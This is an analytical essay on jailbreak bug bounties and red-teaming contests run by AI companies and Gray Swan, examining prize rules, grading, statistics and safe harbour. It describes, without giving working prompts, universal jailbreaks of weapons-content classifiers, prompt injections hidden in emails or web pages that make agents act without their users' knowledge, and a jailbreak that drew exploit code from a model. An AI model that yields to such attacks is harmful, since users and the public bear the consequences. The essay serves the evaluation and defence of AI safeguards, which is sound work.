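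Google (2023) ruled out payment for jailbreaks that affect only the user's own session. It kept this rule in October 2025, when it launched a bounty program for AI flaws with a top reward of $30,000. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google cares about jailbreaks but doesn't think a bounty program is the right way to deal with them. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that by the launch Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products.

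OpenAI (2026) also excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, which covers flaws such as hijacked AI agents, but it runs private programs on particular dangers. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biology program permanent and doubled the prize. Anthropic has run invitation-only rounds since 2024. The table compares the latest published terms. Anthropic's terms come from its January 2026 paper, and OpenAI's come partly from its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

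| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | People it invites, mostly from applications | People it accepts, who must already have a ChatGPT account |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Biological dangers |
| What wins the top prize | One strategy that gets detailed answers to eight questions | One prompt that gets answers to every question (five in spring 2026), in a new chat, without setting off moderation |
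| Top prize | $35,000 | $50,000 |

OpenAI's entrants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers prompts, answers, findings and communications, so a winner may not be allowed to say they won. Anthropic didn't mention confidentiality when it announced its private rounds. In its public program for software flaws, Anthropic lets people publish what they find only with its prior written consent.

In the same policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, though it alone decides what counts as good faith. The policy doesn't mention account bans. Someone without an invitation who finds a jailbreak can email it to the company, but would be relying on a promise written for software flaws. OpenAI's July announcement mentions neither legal action nor bans, and people who depend on their ChatGPT accounts may hesitate to use them for testing.

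### Anthropic's rounds, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of filters that the company had not yet released. The filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are AI models that read requests and answers and block those about weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

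About 800 people applied. Anthropic used a Claude model to score their applications for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and the filters blocked them at least three times. From usage logs and a survey, it estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. The 3,000 hours usually quoted for this round reflects the low end of that range.

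Participants sent in 113 reports, but none of them got the model to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail an unfiltered model gives. Anthropic still paid out $95,000 because it also rewarded partial successes. However, the prototype being tested refused about 44% of ordinary users' traffic. A filter that refused everything would also leave the prize unclaimed, so an unclaimed prize shows little unless the company also publishes how often the system refuses harmless requests.

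Anthropic then retrained the filters on chemical weapons, and the new version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. In February 2025 it invited the public to get the model to answer eight questions on the same subject, one per level. There was no prize until the third day, when Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline because the second needed substantial changes for some questions. It paid the two winners the promised $30,000 and gave the other two $25,000 between them.

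In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then moved the participants to Claude Opus 4. The January 2026 paper gives results for four versions of the system. It counts a jailbreak as high-risk if at least six of the eight questions are answered with at least half the detail an unfiltered model gives.

| Filters | Prompts from testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
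|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter for all chats and a stronger one for suspicious chats | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| The same two stages, with a first check that reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The zero for the third version may not be comparable with the other figures. For that version, Anthropic reports only that no jailbreak matched the detail of an unfiltered model on every question, whereas it required half that detail for the others.

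The fourth version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so its record doesn't depend on refusing almost everything, as the prototype's might have. According to Anthropic, it adds about 1% to the cost of running a model, compared with 23.7% for the filters of early 2025.

For the last two versions of the filters, Anthropic raised the top prize to $35,000, paid a 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer, and cut the rewards for jailbreaks that worked on only a few questions. It also replaced four of the eight questions and gave entrants the old ones, with the grading criteria, for practice.

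Another change dealt with people who had joined to get free access to the model rather than to test it. Anthropic had been giving entrants credits to use the model. It replaced these with access to a special version, partly to prevent misuse. When it counted prompts, it left out users whose requests the filters had rarely refused, since they might not have been testing the model.

The fourth version had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks per prompt, but that rate is based on a single jailbreak. If the fourth version had been as hard to break as the first, a result at least this good would have happened about 15% of the time. The three newer versions together provide stronger evidence of improvement. Testers found 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 prompts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first version. Chance alone would favour the newer versions this strongly less than one time in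 20. But this calculation treats every prompt as a separate attempt, although one person may send thousands to refine a single idea.

### An upper bound from 183 failures

Suppose each of the 183 active entrants in the first round had the same chance *p* of finding a universal jailbreak, independently of the others. The chance that everyone failed is then (1 − *p*)^183, which falls to 5% when:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/183) = 1.6%

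This figure is a 95% upper bound on each entrant's chance of winning, because a higher chance would have made a round without a winner unlikely. It is roughly 3 divided by the number of entrants.

Even if every assumption holds, the bound gives little assurance to a company whose model has millions of users. If each person has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, a round with 183 entrants has no winner 83% of the time. But among 1,000 people of the same ability, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

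The assumption of independence is doubtful because everyone had to get past the same questions. In the first round, only four reports contained an acceptable answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. One very hard question could therefore have stopped everybody, even if the filters were weak on the other nine. Entrants also read the same published jailbreaks and try similar ideas. If the 183 people amounted to only 30 independent attempts, the upper bound would rise to 9.5%.

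The entrants also differed in effort. They spent about 26 hours each on average, but a person who sent 15 prompts counts as much as one who worked for weeks. In the later rounds, the four universal jailbreaks of the first version took their finders an average of 27 hours, by their own estimates, and the one that beat the second version took 100 hours. Few people in a group that averaged 26 hours would have worked that long.

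Counting hours instead of people gives an upper bound of about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours, using the central estimate. But this treats ten people working ten hours each as equivalent to one person working 100 hours, which is unlikely to be right if success comes from developing one idea over a long time. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the fourth version, enough for only 17 efforts of 100 hours even if nobody gave up early.

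### Other entrants, other odds

Skill matters most, because the calculation puts an upper limit only on the average entrant's chance of success, and a company needs to worry about the best attacker. Suppose one person in 100 is an expert with an even chance of breaking the system, and nobody else has any chance. The average chance is then 0.5%, and a random group of 183 people produces no winner 40% of the time. Anyone who hires an expert still has an even chance of breaking the system.

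The public challenge shows how little could be inferred from the first result about other people. Four of the 339 participants (1.2%) passed every level, and one of those four (0.3% of participants) had a universal jailbreak. Both rates are below the 1.6% bound and so consistent with the calculation, but they show that outsiders could break the filters, contrary to what a casual reader might have concluded from it. The count of 339 apparently excludes everyone who failed the first question, since Anthropic gives the same number for the people who passed it.

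Nobody could have predicted the challenge's result from the bound. The public entrants had not gone through a selection process, and they faced fewer questions on a narrower subject. They could also have an answer graded immediately, whereas first-round entrants mostly got one set of feedback and one retry per report. It is impossible to tell which of these differences produced the winners.

Bounty participants sent 569,000 prompts to the third version of the filters without winning the top prize. But Anthropic discloses in a footnote that expert testers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

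Some people may also be able to win but choose not to. If a share *w* of finders would report to the company, a round without a winner puts an upper bound only on *p* × *w*. The upper bound on *p* is then 1.6% divided by *w*, which is 3.2% if half would report and 16% if one in ten would.

The pay gives skilled people little reason to take part. In the first round, $95,000 for 4,720 hours of work came to about $20 an hour. Someone who expects a 20% chance of success after 100 hours of work can expect $30 an hour from a $15,000 prize and $100 an hour from a $50,000 prize. Outside buyers compete less for jailbreaks than for software flaws, but some people who find jailbreaks want public credit, which a non-disclosure agreement may deny them.

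A low prize can also limit how far people develop a jailbreak. First-round entrants earned their reward once an answer was half as detailed as an unfiltered model's, so they gained nothing by improving it further. Anthropic acknowledges that larger incentives might have produced more powerful jailbreaks. Its later bonus for detailed answers gives people a reason to continue, though a 5% increase is small.

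When OpenAI doubled its prize to $50,000, it didn't say whether anyone had won the earlier one. A company might raise a prize to test its safeguards harder after nobody has won, or to get more reports after someone has. Outsiders can't conclude anything from the size of the prize unless they know how many people have won.

### Answers that satisfy the grader

A company can't ask entrants to prove that an answer would help someone build a weapon, so it has to pay for something easier to measure. Anthropic collected an unfiltered model's answers to each question, and an AI model turned their key points into a checklist. Another model counted how many of those points appeared in an entrant's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unfiltered model's average.

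Suppose the checklist has 12 points and the unfiltered model averages ten, so five are enough to pass. An answer that has a 50% chance of mentioning each point, and never explains how the points fit together, passes 81% of the time. Something similar happened in the first round, when many of the highest-scoring reports contained either very long answers that covered the checklist through volume or answers to a vaguer and less harmful question. Anthropic's staff read some of these answers and judged them much less useful than one would expect from their scores.

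The grader can also reject valid answers. In the public challenge, a Claude model did the grading and refused to grade about 1% of submissions, rising to 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic found that regrading would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. Most of the people affected resubmitted. In a program with one retry, someone could lose the prize because of a mistake like this.

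Fast grading helps entrants improve their jailbreaks, but also helps them learn what the grader rewards. Real attackers don't have one and would have to test the model's instructions in a laboratory. A company could give fast feedback on practice questions and have experts read the answers to the final questions before it pays.

The headline result also depends on what the company counts as a universal jailbreak. Nine first-round reports had more than six of the ten questions answered at half detail, but none had more than five answered at full detail. Anthropic's 2026 paper describes a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions. By that description, the first round produced at least nine universal jailbreaks if half-detail answers count, and possibly none if only full-detail answers do.

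Anthropic set a high standard because a dangerous project takes many steps. If someone needs ten answers and a jailbreak has a 60% chance of producing each one, the chance of getting all ten is only 0.6%. This assumes that the failures are independent and that the person can't find the missing answers elsewhere. Someone with partial training might need only the two or three hardest answers, and a jailbreak that supplied those would earn a small reward at most.

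One report in the first round seemed to answer all ten questions. Anthropic did not count it as a universal jailbreak because a software error had let participants see up to 128 more tokens, or word fragments, after the filter flagged an answer. The decision makes sense if the purpose is to measure the filter, but an attacker doesn't care which part of the product failed. Anthropic has since written that such errors can amount to effective jailbreaks and that companies need to test the whole system.

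### Disputes over what counts as a jailbreak

In June 2026 a disagreement over this definition led Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5. Before the release, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty program without finding a universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek. Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

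The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called this a narrow potential jailbreak that did not justify recalling a model. According to Techzine, Katie Moussouris, a founder of bug bounty programs, said that she was the only outside expert to have read the report and that no jailbreak had occurred.

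The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. By then, Anthropic had tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but refused more harmless programming requests. The bounty result and the Amazon report were compatible because testers had looked for a jailbreak that worked across many tasks, while the government acted on one that worked on a few.

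Soon after restoring the model, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. At the same time, it opened a program for reports of these jailbreaks, but named no prize. The scale scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest overall rating, whatever its other scores.

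A common scale would make disputes like the one in June easier to resolve, but it makes payment less predictable if a company bases rewards on it. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been severe in December 2021, when few tools could find the flaw, but would be harmless today, when every scanner can. Someone who finds a jailbreak could therefore lose the reward if a rival company released a more capable model while he was writing his report. Grading each report against the tools available when he began work would reduce that risk, though he would have to document the date.

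### How a scope can shrink to nothing

Each exclusion in a bounty's rules can be reasonable. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude harmful answers that are already available online, since the model adds little danger by repeating them. They also exclude problems that Google already knows about, although a finder can't check what Google knew. OpenAI's rule against triggering moderation makes sense if the company would catch a flagged user early.

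Exclusions that are each reasonable can together disqualify almost every working jailbreak. Suppose a program requires a jailbreak to use a single prompt, get answers to every question, work in a new chat, trigger no moderation flag and rely on a method the company doesn't already know. If each condition independently rules out half of all working jailbreaks, only one in 32 qualifies. Even if entrants found 20 different jailbreaks that worked in some way, there would be a 53% chance that none qualified, and the company could then truthfully announce that nobody had won.

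OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) both required answers to ten questions. The GPT-5 round also offered $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten with several different prompts. That prize measured a realistic danger, because a patient attacker wouldn't mind using a different prompt for each question. The GPT-5.5 round cut the number of questions to five, which probably made the top prize easier to win, but it no longer had a fixed prize for using several prompts.

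A company can show that its exclusions aren't hiding successes by publishing how many reports it rejected under each rule. Anthropic did this for its first round. Of the 113 reports, reviewers marked 17 as not applicable, removed 9 for attacking the wrong subject and dropped 2 that their senders had replaced. Anthropic also published how many questions each of the remaining 85 had answered, so outsiders can recount the results using a different definition of success.

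Claims made outside a bounty are harder to assess. A researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its release. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general public information. Fable 5 passes some sensitive requests to an older model, which may explain part of the confusion. There were no agreed questions or grader, so readers had to choose between the researcher's word and the company's.

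### Invitation-only entry

Restricting entry limits how many people see dangerous answers and learn methods that still work. This helps most when a company tests unreleased filters, as Anthropic did in its first round, because nobody else can attack them yet. It helps less with a released model such as GPT-5.6, which anyone can try to jailbreak. In that case, restricting entry mainly limits who can be paid, although the non-disclosure agreement may keep successful methods from spreading until the company has blocked them.

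Anthropic gives a more practical reason for inviting people: a small group gets faster feedback. Invitations also filter reports, since the company reads one application from each person instead of an unlimited number of reports.

The drawback is a smaller pool of talent. In the first round, 183 of about 800 applicants, or 23%, took part. Suppose four of the 800 could have broken the filters. If selection and dropout had been random, there would have been a 35% chance that none of the four took part. Anthropic selected partly for skill, which should have lowered that chance, but a good written application is an imperfect sign of jailbreaking skill. Some capable people also never apply, because they want to stay anonymous or won't accept a non-disclosure agreement.

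Companies can recover some of what they lose. Since May 2025, Anthropic has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public sites, if the jailbreaks unlock help with biological weapons. This brings in methods whose inventors would never have joined the program. A company could also publish harmless practice questions, protect them with the same kind of filter, and invite anyone who gets past it to join the program. Entrants would then have to demonstrate the skill the company wants to test before they could see the dangerous questions.

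## Crowdsourced red-teaming contests

In a contest, many people attack the same systems at the same time, whereas the organiser of a standing bounty waits for someone to find a flaw. The contest organiser announces a fixed prize pool, a deadline and a scoreboard. The pool caps her spending, much as an LMSR caps a sponsor's loss, because an extra success changes how she divides the money but not the total she pays.

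Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, has run 19 contests since September 2024. The first had 631 entrants and $40,000 in prizes, according to Gray Swan. In March and April 2025 the company ran a much larger contest with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Entrants tried to make AI agents break their rules in simulated jobs, for instance by disclosing a patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, each of which Gray Swan calls a break.

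The prize pool was $171,800, or about 10 cents per attempt and $2.77 per break. Gray Swan paid cash to 161 people, so more than nine in ten entrants received none.

### What each scoring rule rewards

If a contest paid $5 for every successful attempt, someone could reword one attack 1,000 times and collect $5,000. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* counted only one break per person for each combination of model and scenario. If a week's round had 22 models and nine scenarios, a single attack could count at most 198 times.

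The rules also divided part of the pool among all breaks instead of paying a fixed price for each. In Gray Swan's example, 3,000 breaks split $15,000, so each is worth $5. If every entrant doubles their number of breaks by adding variants, each break is worth $2.50 and nobody earns more, but the judges have twice as many to check. Each entrant still has a reason to add variants, because their share shrinks if others add them and they don't.

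Even with a limit of one break per target, a person can earn many rewards for one idea. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, looked for near-identical attacks among the successes in a later Gray Swan contest. One person had written all 63 attacks in the largest group, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Knowing that an attack works so widely is useful, but scoring by the number of breaks counts it as 63 discoveries.

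A contest that gives the whole prize to the leader rewards secrecy. *Who Moved the Frontier* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) studies contests in which people improve a shared solution and each accepted improvement becomes public. If $1,000 goes to whoever is ahead at the deadline, a rival can copy the leader's work, add a tiny improvement and take the money. The leader is therefore better off showing nothing until the last minute. Gray Swan prevents this copying by forbidding entrants to share their breaks until 30 days after the contest.

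Prizes for first, second and third place reward people who enter twice. Zanolini and Le replayed the published prize schedule of a contest on speeding up a defence against quantum computers. In one period, the winner of one track would have collected $9,600 instead of $6,000 by entering the same work under two names. Gray Swan allows one registration per person, but that rule is as hard for a contest to enforce as for a bookmaker.

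Zanolini and Le recommend paying for each improvement according to the score before and after it. If Carol raises the score from 0 to 4 and Alice raises it from 4 to 14, then at $100 a point Carol earns $400 and Alice earns $1,000. Alice would still earn $1,000 if she split her work into ten steps or used ten names. This is a market scoring rule, like the LMSR.

A red-teaming contest could copy this by paying only for the first break of each model in each scenario. The 2025 contest had at most 968 such combinations, so the pool would have come to about $177 for each. A second account would earn nothing extra. However, nobody would have a reason to break the same combination again, so the organiser would learn which combinations people could break but little about how easily.

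Luck complicates any of these rules, because a model may refuse a request 99 times and comply the next time. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries, and it then scores the same as an attack that works every time. Zanolini and Le would charge a fee for each submission and base the payment on fresh runs of the attack. If a break pays $5 and a worthless attempt succeeds 1% of the time, a 5-cent fee removes the expected profit.

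### Speed, accuracy and help from AI

Organisers can reward late submissions less to discourage participants from holding back what they find. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams built automated systems to find and repair software flaws. *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, says that immediate submissions earned full points and last-minute ones earned half. A team would therefore keep a find until the end only if waiting more than doubled its value.

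*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a milder penalty in a contest on attacking an email assistant. A team's score for a level depended partly on *k*, the number of teams that had solved it earlier:

multiplier = max(0.75, 0.95^*k*)

The first team to solve a level got full credit, the second got 95%, and no later team got less than 75%. A level was also worth fewer points as more teams solved it, so a team that helped a rival lowered its own score.

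DARPA's contest penalised inaccurate submissions too. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report on one of the competing systems, the organisers multiplied a team's points on each challenge by an accuracy factor, and false submissions lowered that factor. A team that already has points therefore risks losing some of them, as it would a deposit, but a team with none loses nothing by guessing.

Ranking people by their success rate can make that rate unreliable as a measurement. In GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a contest run by the mobile operators' trade association, failed attempts carry no penalty, but the success rate breaks ties. Entrants who expect a close finish therefore have an incentive to practise elsewhere and submit only attacks that work, which makes the target look weaker than it is.

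Many contests also restrict help from AI. Gray Swan's 2025 rules required people to write every attack by hand. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), a paper on hacking contests, argues that such limits are nearly unenforceable online because organisers can rarely detect a violation. Suppose an entrant expects to win $1,000 without AI and $5,000 with it, but gets nothing if caught. Cheating pays unless the chance of being caught is above 80%. If being caught would also exclude him from future contests worth $10,000 to him, a 27% chance is enough to deter him. One online event, RitzSec, banned about a hundred teams after it closed, which should make future threats of a ban more credible.

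By October 2026, Gray Swan's rules allowed AI agents but required a human to direct each one, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). The company bars anyone who lets an agent misbehave unattended. A contest with these rules measures what people and AI tools can do together, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of a contest for people working without AI.

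### Who decides what is new

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two models that anyone can download and offered $500,000 for flaws in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. It ran the contest on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. The flaws had to be ones that nobody had identified before, according to Weedon's *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (2025). MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 5,900 people in over 600 teams took part.

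Rewarding novelty removes the incentive to submit variants, but judges then have to decide which findings are new. Each team could submit up to five distinct findings, with experiments that judges could reproduce. If 600 teams had each submitted five, judges would have had 3,000 findings to assess. At an hour per finding, nearly 40 experts would have had to work full time for the two weeks or so that the schedule allowed.

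OpenAI also couldn't see how hard people had tried. The model runs on most laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so entrants could test it at home and report only their successes. The contest could therefore produce descriptions of flaws, but not the share of attempts that succeeded.

Judges may disagree with entrants even about what a flaw is. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the second large public contest on generative AI at the hacking conference DEF CON, held over two days in August 2024 after the first in 2023. Entrants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a filter meant to block harmful requests. They had to show that the system behaved in a way its published documentation ruled out. The 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 pool.

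Most entrants submitted a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer. That would be good evidence of an ordinary software bug, but everyone already knew that the filter sometimes failed, so the judges wanted proof of a systematic weakness. Suppose the filter's documented miss rate is 2% of harmful requests. One miss is consistent with that rate, but five misses in 20 requests on one subject would happen by chance in fewer than one in 20,000 such sets of requests. This calculation is valid only if the entrant didn't make 1,000 requests and pick the worst 20. The DEF CON organisers could check this because their software recorded every prompt and answer.

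During the first day, the judges added a $50 reward for an interesting single prompt and kept a $500 reward for a systematic flaw. Entrants soon found that they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each. Two hundred of those payments would have emptied the pool, so that evening the judges stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. The change frustrated a security engineer who had relied on those payments. He then documented broader failures and earned $2,350 in all, almost a third of the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the small rewards, and recommend keeping them but limiting how many a person can collect.

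Other disputes concerned the documentation. It described OLMo as supporting all common uses, which one participant took to include legal advice. The participant showed that the model readily gave such advice and sometimes invented facts. The organisers accepted the report and added a statement that the model was not for legal advice. The warning was useful, but it also shows that a sponsor can settle a complaint by promising less. The judges also discovered that they had connected the filter to the model more loosely than they intended, so some entrants had found a fault in the contest's setup as well as in the model. Whether an answer was harmful could depend on the user's intentions or on local law, so the judges could not settle it with a score.

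### What a success rate measures

The later contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied ran for three weeks in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 entrants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email or a web page, to try to make the agent do something harmful without telling its user. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

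Even the overall success rate depends on which attempts one counts. Entrants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. But they saw the agent's response before deciding whether to ask for a verdict, and they asked for one on only 67,634 attempts. Of those, 12.8% succeeded.

None of these percentages is the chance that an ordinary user will come to harm. A rough estimate of that needs two more numbers:

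successful attacks per day = items the agent reads × share that contain an attack × success rate

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 items from outside sources a day, one in 10,000 contains an attack, and 0.5% of attacks succeed. The user can expect one successful attack every five and a half years. A company that runs 10,000 such agents can expect five a day. If attacks are 100 times as common, both rates rise a hundredfold, and a contest can't show how common attacks are.

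The success rate would also be different outside the contest. Entrants could read the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, while a real attacker would usually have to guess both, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange. Real attackers can sometimes use several exchanges, which the contest didn't test. They can also keep trying, and if each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 39% chance of at least one success.

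Entrants also choose where to spend their time, which can make equally secure models look different. Suppose attacks on either of two models succeed 10% of the time in an easy scenario and 1% in a hard one. If entrants spend 80% of their attempts on the easy scenario for the first model and 20% for the second, attacks succeed 8.2% of the time on the first and 2.8% on the second. Gray Swan reduced this problem by hiding the models' names and shuffling their order for each entrant. Most models drew 130 to 160 attackers, but the number of attempts still varied, and a few skilled people had a large effect on the results.

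Entrants can use what they learn from attacking one model against the next. When researchers reran successful attacks, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus. A model can therefore look worse when a contest also includes stronger models, because people develop better attacks on those. A model can also look worse if it is added late. Gray Swan added OpenAI's o3 late in the spring 2025 contest, after entrants had practised for weeks, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated o3's attack success rate.

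Low rates can also be misleading because entrants may save their best finds for a contest with larger prizes, as finders do when they expect a higher bounty. And the result depends on who enters. In a 2026 contest run by IMDA, a Singapore government agency, getting past one system took 1.09 hours in English but no time in Khmer (IMDA, 2026). A contest with only English-speaking entrants would have missed that weakness.

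### New rounds and fresh tests

If a sponsor saved the successful attacks and ran them on every new model, developers would soon train their models to resist them. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers keep changing their methods. It recommends contests as a source of attacks that people have adapted to current defences.

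Gray Swan now repeats its contests with new models and scenarios. In October 2026 it started a contest with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and released new scenarios each week until November 2. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for the latest contest, held from November 16 to 27 with 24 models. Attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts on GPT-6.1 Terra and in 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The company keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

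New scenarios keep a test from becoming outdated but make progress harder to measure. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models in late 2025 and from 0.3% to 11.4% a year later, but the models, tasks and entrants had all changed. An organiser can correct for some of this by including an old model in each round. If attackers beat it 3% of the time last year and 6% this year, the new round is probably about twice as hard for models. A new model that attackers beat 4% of the time this year would then have had a rate of about 2% last year. This assumes that new scenarios and better attackers affect both models equally, which they may not if people have spent a year practising on the old one.

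The supply of skilled entrants can also change. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because testing agents takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. The top performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. If people like him stop competing, success rates will fall even if the models are no safer. Gray Swan has responded with beginner challenges and training certificates, and in 2025 it offered $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to break a model.

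### Safe harbour outside a contest

A contest permits people to attack particular systems in a particular month. Someone who finds a flaw in an ordinary product at another time may fear being sued or losing their account. If a tester values her account at $5,000 and sees a 10% chance of a ban, her expected loss is $500, which would cancel out the larger of the two DEF CON rewards.

Safe-harbour proposals aim to protect people who test AI systems in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue these testers or suspend their accounts. McGregor and colleagues want this protection to apply even where a company has no formal reporting program. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state that outside evaluators could reveal more than companies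 disclose themselves if they had clear safe harbours, but it did not endorse a particular bill.

It is hard to tell a tester from an attacker who claims to be one. A company could protect only people who register before they start, but this would exclude anyone who finds a flaw by accident or needs to stay anonymous. It could judge each case afterwards, but a company with an embarrassing flaw has a reason to decide that the finder acted in bad faith. A university or nonprofit could decide instead. Even then, the company can waive only its own legal claims. It can't promise that prosecutors won't bring charges, or that other people won't sue if a test damages their systems.

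### Evaluators inside the company

Contest organisers decide how much access entrants get. Entrants on Gray Swan's public platform test models with their safeguards on. The company also runs private contests for AI labs, where vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements sometimes test models without safeguards. In late 2026, two labs went further and let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

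In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited publishing rights. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

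People with this kind of access could answer questions that contestants can't. They might learn how often real attackers target the product, the number missing from the calculation of users' risk. They could also find out whether a lab's own tests had already revealed a weakness, or whether an unreleased model behaves worse than the public one. But the access also makes them insiders who may learn launch dates, so they need the same betting rules as employees.

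They also depend on the company in ways that contest entrants don't. If a lab can end the arrangement or narrow its scope, evaluators who want to stay have a reason to be careful about what they criticise. Readers also have to allow for what the lab may have removed from the reports. Suppose evaluators find a serious problem in 20 of 100 models, and redactions hide half of those problems without leaving a visible gap. Then 90 reports look clean, but 10 of them (11%) conceal a serious problem. Marking every redaction would at least show readers which reports to doubt.

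Anthropic's limit to narrow redactions protects METR more than a general right to remove confidential information would, though much depends on how the company interprets "narrow". OpenAI's four assessors can compare findings only as far as their agreements allow, but four groups are harder to influence than one. Delaying a report can matter as much as redacting it. If a lab releases a new model every two months, readers of a report that arrives three months late will already be using the next model.
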